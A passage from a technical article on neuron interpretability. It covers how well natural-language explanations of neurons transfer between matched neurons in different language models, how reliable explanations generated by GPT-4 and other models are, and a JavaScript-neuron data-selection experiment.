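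rp − √((1 − r²)(1 − p²)) and rp + √((1 − r²)(1 − p²))

To see why, rescale the predictions e and the activations a and b so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. We can split e and b into a part that follows a and a remainder that is uncorrelated with a:

e = r·a + √(1 − r²)·u

b = p·a + √(1 − p²)·v

Here u and v also have mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying the two lines and averaging gives rp + √((1 − r²)(1 − p²)) × corr(u, v), where the correlation corr(u, v) can be anything from −1 to 1.

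For an explanation that correlates with neuron A at 0.8, the limits are:

| Correlation of A with B | Lowest possible correlation of the explanation with B | If u and v are unrelated | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.12 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The lower limit is above zero only if r² + p² is greater than 1. At a correlation of 0.5, the threshold that separated matched from unmatched units in the 2015 image classifiers, even a good explanation of the first neuron might be unrelated to the second. Explanations of the universal neurons of Gurnee and colleagues are somewhat safer to carry over, because subtracting the rotated baseline means those neurons need a correlation above 0.5 to qualify. Rosetta Neurons have no minimum correlation, so the label doesn't guarantee that an explanation of one neuron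 applies to its match.

The formula applies only if all the correlations come from the same inputs. Published scores for explanations often come from a few passages, half of them chosen because they activate the neuron strongly, whereas neuron matches come from millions of tokens of ordinary text, so combining the two published numbers could give the wrong limits. Gurnee and colleagues ran their yes-or-no tests on the same kind of text as their matching, which makes those results easier to use. For these tests, r is the square root of the share of variance that the label explains, so a label that explains 64% of the variance has an r of 0.8.

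Where the result falls between the limits depends on what the explanation leaves out. Suppose a shared feature accounts for 80% of the variance of each of two neurons, A and B, and the rest is unrelated between them. The neurons then correlate at 0.8. A label that describes only the shared feature correlates at 0.89 with both A and B, so it fits B as well as it fits A. A perfect description of A, including everything peculiar to that neuron, correlates at 1 with A but only at 0.8 with B, so the less complete label is better to reuse.

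This is a reason to write labels from both neurons' activations rather than from one neuron's top examples. To illustrate their matches, Dravid and colleagues showed a language model the top 20 passages for a set of matched neurons, with a heatmap of where each model's neuron fired, and asked for a single summary of fewer than ten words. They did not score these labels on each neuron, which would have directly tested whether one explanation fits both.

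### How well explanations fit in the first place

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron from passages that activated it. It then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones. The explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

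OpenAI reported that the vast majority of its neuron explanations scored poorly and that its method did worse on larger models. It also warned that the explanations leave out a neuron's downstream effects. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences.

Even the best of these explanations were unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit each explanation, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fit the explanation.

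On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fit their explanations, and only 50% of the text that activated them fit those explanations. The average F1 score, which combines the two percentages and is 1 for a perfect explanation, was 0.56. One neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

The original score could easily miss such errors. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation is "2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the five random passages have only a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake. Among the 300 explanations, those with higher scores did not tend to have a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1), though the scores were between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that makes a relationship hard to detect.

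Huang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations identify neurons that the model uses. They replaced a neuron's activation on one prompt with its activation on another. For example, GPT-2 XL might be given "The year after 2023 is" with one neuron set to the activation it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the model relies on that neuron for the year, it should now answer 2001.

They ran tests of this kind on groups of neurons for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. Groups chosen using GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as random groups, except for numbers, where they had somewhat more. Groups chosen by measuring which neurons fired on the right words had far more effect. They found no task in which changing one neuron changed the answer. Some explanations may still be right, because other neurons may do the same job, and Arora and colleagues later found a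 single neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that did change the model's answers. But the comparison between groups suggests that a short measurement on the model being studied is a better way to find the relevant neurons than relying on explanations.

Vague wording makes labels look more transferable than they are. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contain the phrase "related to". A label like "pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza, so it will seem to fit more neurons, in any model, than a precise label would.

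### Newer tests of explanations

A good score may also depend little on the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for simple rules that could match the published scores without using the explanations. On 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the actual activations. A rule that predicted 1 for every token in the five strongly activating passages and 0 for all other tokens reached 0.227. GPT-4 did not know which passages these were, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it shows that a simple rule can reach a correlation of 0.16 without an explanation.

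The explanations did contain some information. When Chen used a newer model called Jev in place of GPT-4, the average correlation was 0.197 with the right explanations and 0.017 with the explanations shuffled among the neurons. But an explanation that fits its own neuron this loosely is hardly worth applying to a neuron in another model. If an explanation's predictions correlate at 0.16 with its own neuron, and that neuron correlates at 0.9 with its counterpart on the same passages, the predictions' correlation with the counterpart could still be anywhere from −0.29 to 0.57.

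Chen found a similar problem in fuzzing, a common test of autoencoder features. A language model is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In stored tests of features from GPT-2 small, passages that did not activate the feature had 3.6 marks on average, and those that did had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the inactive passages, was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models (both averaged over active and inactive passages). There is no sign that the language models relied on this shortcut, and the accuracy of one of them barely changed when Chen removed it. Still, 83.8% is weaker support for the explanations than it seems, because counting marks does better.

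More recent descriptions of neurons are better, but far from reliable. Avrahamy and colleagues split each neuron's weights into components and had a language model describe each component. To test a description, they generated 40 examples that fit it and 40 that did not, and checked whether the neuron's average activation was significantly higher on the examples that fit. They tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. Between 46% and 71% of descriptions passed, depending on the layer, compared with 17% to 25% by chance. Whole-neuron descriptions made by combining the component descriptions won two to three times as many direct comparisons as the best descriptions based on activating text.

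One advantage of the test is that nobody chose the examples for their activations. But it is lenient, because a neuron can fire more on cooking than on other topics and still fire on many of those topics. Even so, almost three in ten descriptions failed it in the best layer.

### An AI judge for images

Dravid and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge whether neurons in vision models respond to a single visual feature. To check GPT-5.4, they tested whether it could predict which images activate a neuron. They showed it the 20 images that activated the neuron most strongly, with maps of where the neuron fired, then asked it to pick out the activating images from ten new ones. Five of the ten were the neuron's next strongest, and the other five were chosen at random from the half of all images that activated it least.

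GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time over five groups of 100 random neurons from an OpenCLIP model, compared with 50% for guessing. It found 70% of the activating images, and 87% of the images it picked were correct. People did about as well in a similar test by Zimmermann and colleagues.

This is good evidence that a typical neuron's top images share something a viewer can recognise in the next few. It doesn't show what causes the neuron's weaker activations, because the test left out everything between the 25 strongest images and the bottom half. It also doesn't show how useful the judge's written description would be on its own, because the judge could still see the original 20 images. Nor does it show that the judge can tell one feature from two. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, and both are among its top 20 images, predicting the next five is no harder.

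### The JavaScript neuron

The most thorough test of a recurring neuron on new data examined unit 11168 in layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B, which fires on JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues found it when they matched Pythia with OPT on text from the Pile. They chose it because it had the strongest activations of the Rosetta Neurons whose top passages a language model had labelled as JavaScript. For comparison, they used the same rule to pick a neuron without a counterpart, unit 12873 in the same layer. They chose both neurons before looking at the new data.

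The new data came from CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions (short, self-contained pieces of code) in six programming languages. About 6% of its training text, or 16 million tokens, is JavaScript. For each neuron, the researchers ranked all the functions by the neuron's average activation and took them from the top until they had 16 million tokens. They then trained GPT-2 1.5B further on the selected functions and measured its perplexity on other JavaScript code.

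| How the researchers chose the functions | F1 for finding JavaScript | Perplexity on JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| At random | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Neuron without a counterpart | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Rosetta Neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True language labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The Rosetta Neuron selected nearly all the JavaScript and little else. Training on its selection worked as well as training on the true JavaScript subset, with a difference of 0.01 that is well within the variation between runs. Prompting Pythia-6.9B to name the language of each function also gave an F1 of 0.98, but took twice as long because it needed all 32 layers instead of the first 16. A standard method that uses examples of JavaScript to select data by word statistics reached an F1 of 0.83.

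The neuron without a counterpart was hardly better than chance at finding JavaScript, but the text it selected still improved the model more than a random selection did. It tended to select other web code, such as PHP, which is probably similar enough to JavaScript to help. Its label was therefore too narrow rather than completely wrong, since the top passages had been a poor guide to what else activated the neuron.

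For the Rosetta Neuron, the experiment supports more than the claim about top examples. To reach an F1 of 0.98, the neuron had to activate more strongly on thousands of ordinary JavaScript functions than on nearly all the functions in other languages. Still, the functions come from public GitHub code, as does the Pile's code, so the text was new but of a familiar kind. CodeSearchNet has no ordinary prose and no TypeScript, a close relative of JavaScript, so the neuron might fire on either without lowering its score. The researchers also did not test how the neuron affects Pythia's own predictions.

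The experiment doesn't test whether the label carries over. GPT-2 is only trained on the data, and neither its neurons nor the original neuron's counterpart in OPT-6.7B is used to choose that data. To test whether "JavaScript" is the right label for both the original neuron and its counterpart, researchers could rank the same functions by the OPT neuron's activations and recalculate the F1.

The comparison also covers only one recurring neuron and one other. Some neurons without a counterpart in OPT may be just as selective, and some convincing labels for Rosetta Neurons may do badly on new data. A similar test of several dozen labels would show whether labels for recurring neurons are more likely to be accurate on new data.

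### What to check before reusing an explanation

Anyone who wants to copy a label from neuron A to neuron B should make these checks:

1. Find the correlation for that particular pair. It isn't enough to know that the neurons passed a matching rule.
2. Score the explanation on B directly, and compare the result with the score of an explanation taken from some other neuron. This takes little extra work, since matching the neurons already required running both models on the same text.
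3. Include text that fits the explanation but was not selected for activating either neuron, as well as text that activates B only weakly.
4. Test what B does downstream separately.
5. Repeat the test on the kind of text for which the label will be used.

To check the downstream effect, one can start with the tokens that B's output weights favour, then switch off the neuron and any near-duplicates. It may help to give each neuron two labels, one for the text that activates it and one for the continuations it contributes to, as *ADAG* (2026) does with separate prompts. One label may fit the counterpart when the other doesn't.

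Counterpart neurons in different models may respond to the same common feature but to different rarer ones, as near-duplicates within a model may. Average scores would barely show this difference. It matters little for a general description of the model, but a lot for using the neuron to detect something unusual.

### Models after post-training

Most people use language models that have gone through post-training, the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Dravid and colleagues did not include these models in their matching, so the labels for Rosetta Neurons come from models that few people use directly. They leave the effect of post-training on universal neurons to future work.

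The question is fairly easy to study for a single model before and after post-training. Post-training starts from the existing weights, so each neuron keeps its place and researchers don't need to search for a counterpart. They can run both versions on the same text and correlate each neuron's activations across the two. Du and colleagues' comparison of entropy neurons is encouraging, but it covered only the weights of a small and unusual group.

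Comparing two assistants from different families is harder. Each developer marks conversation turns differently, so the models don't normally receive quite the same text. Neurons that respond to instructions or refusals may also depend on each developer's post-training choices. Avrahamy and colleagues showed that researchers can describe and test neurons in post-trained models, but they did not compare the descriptions between models. Qwen2.5 also comes in post-trained versions, but Dravid and colleagues matched neurons only in its base version. Researchers could begin by checking how many of its Rosetta Neurons still match their old counterparts after post-training.
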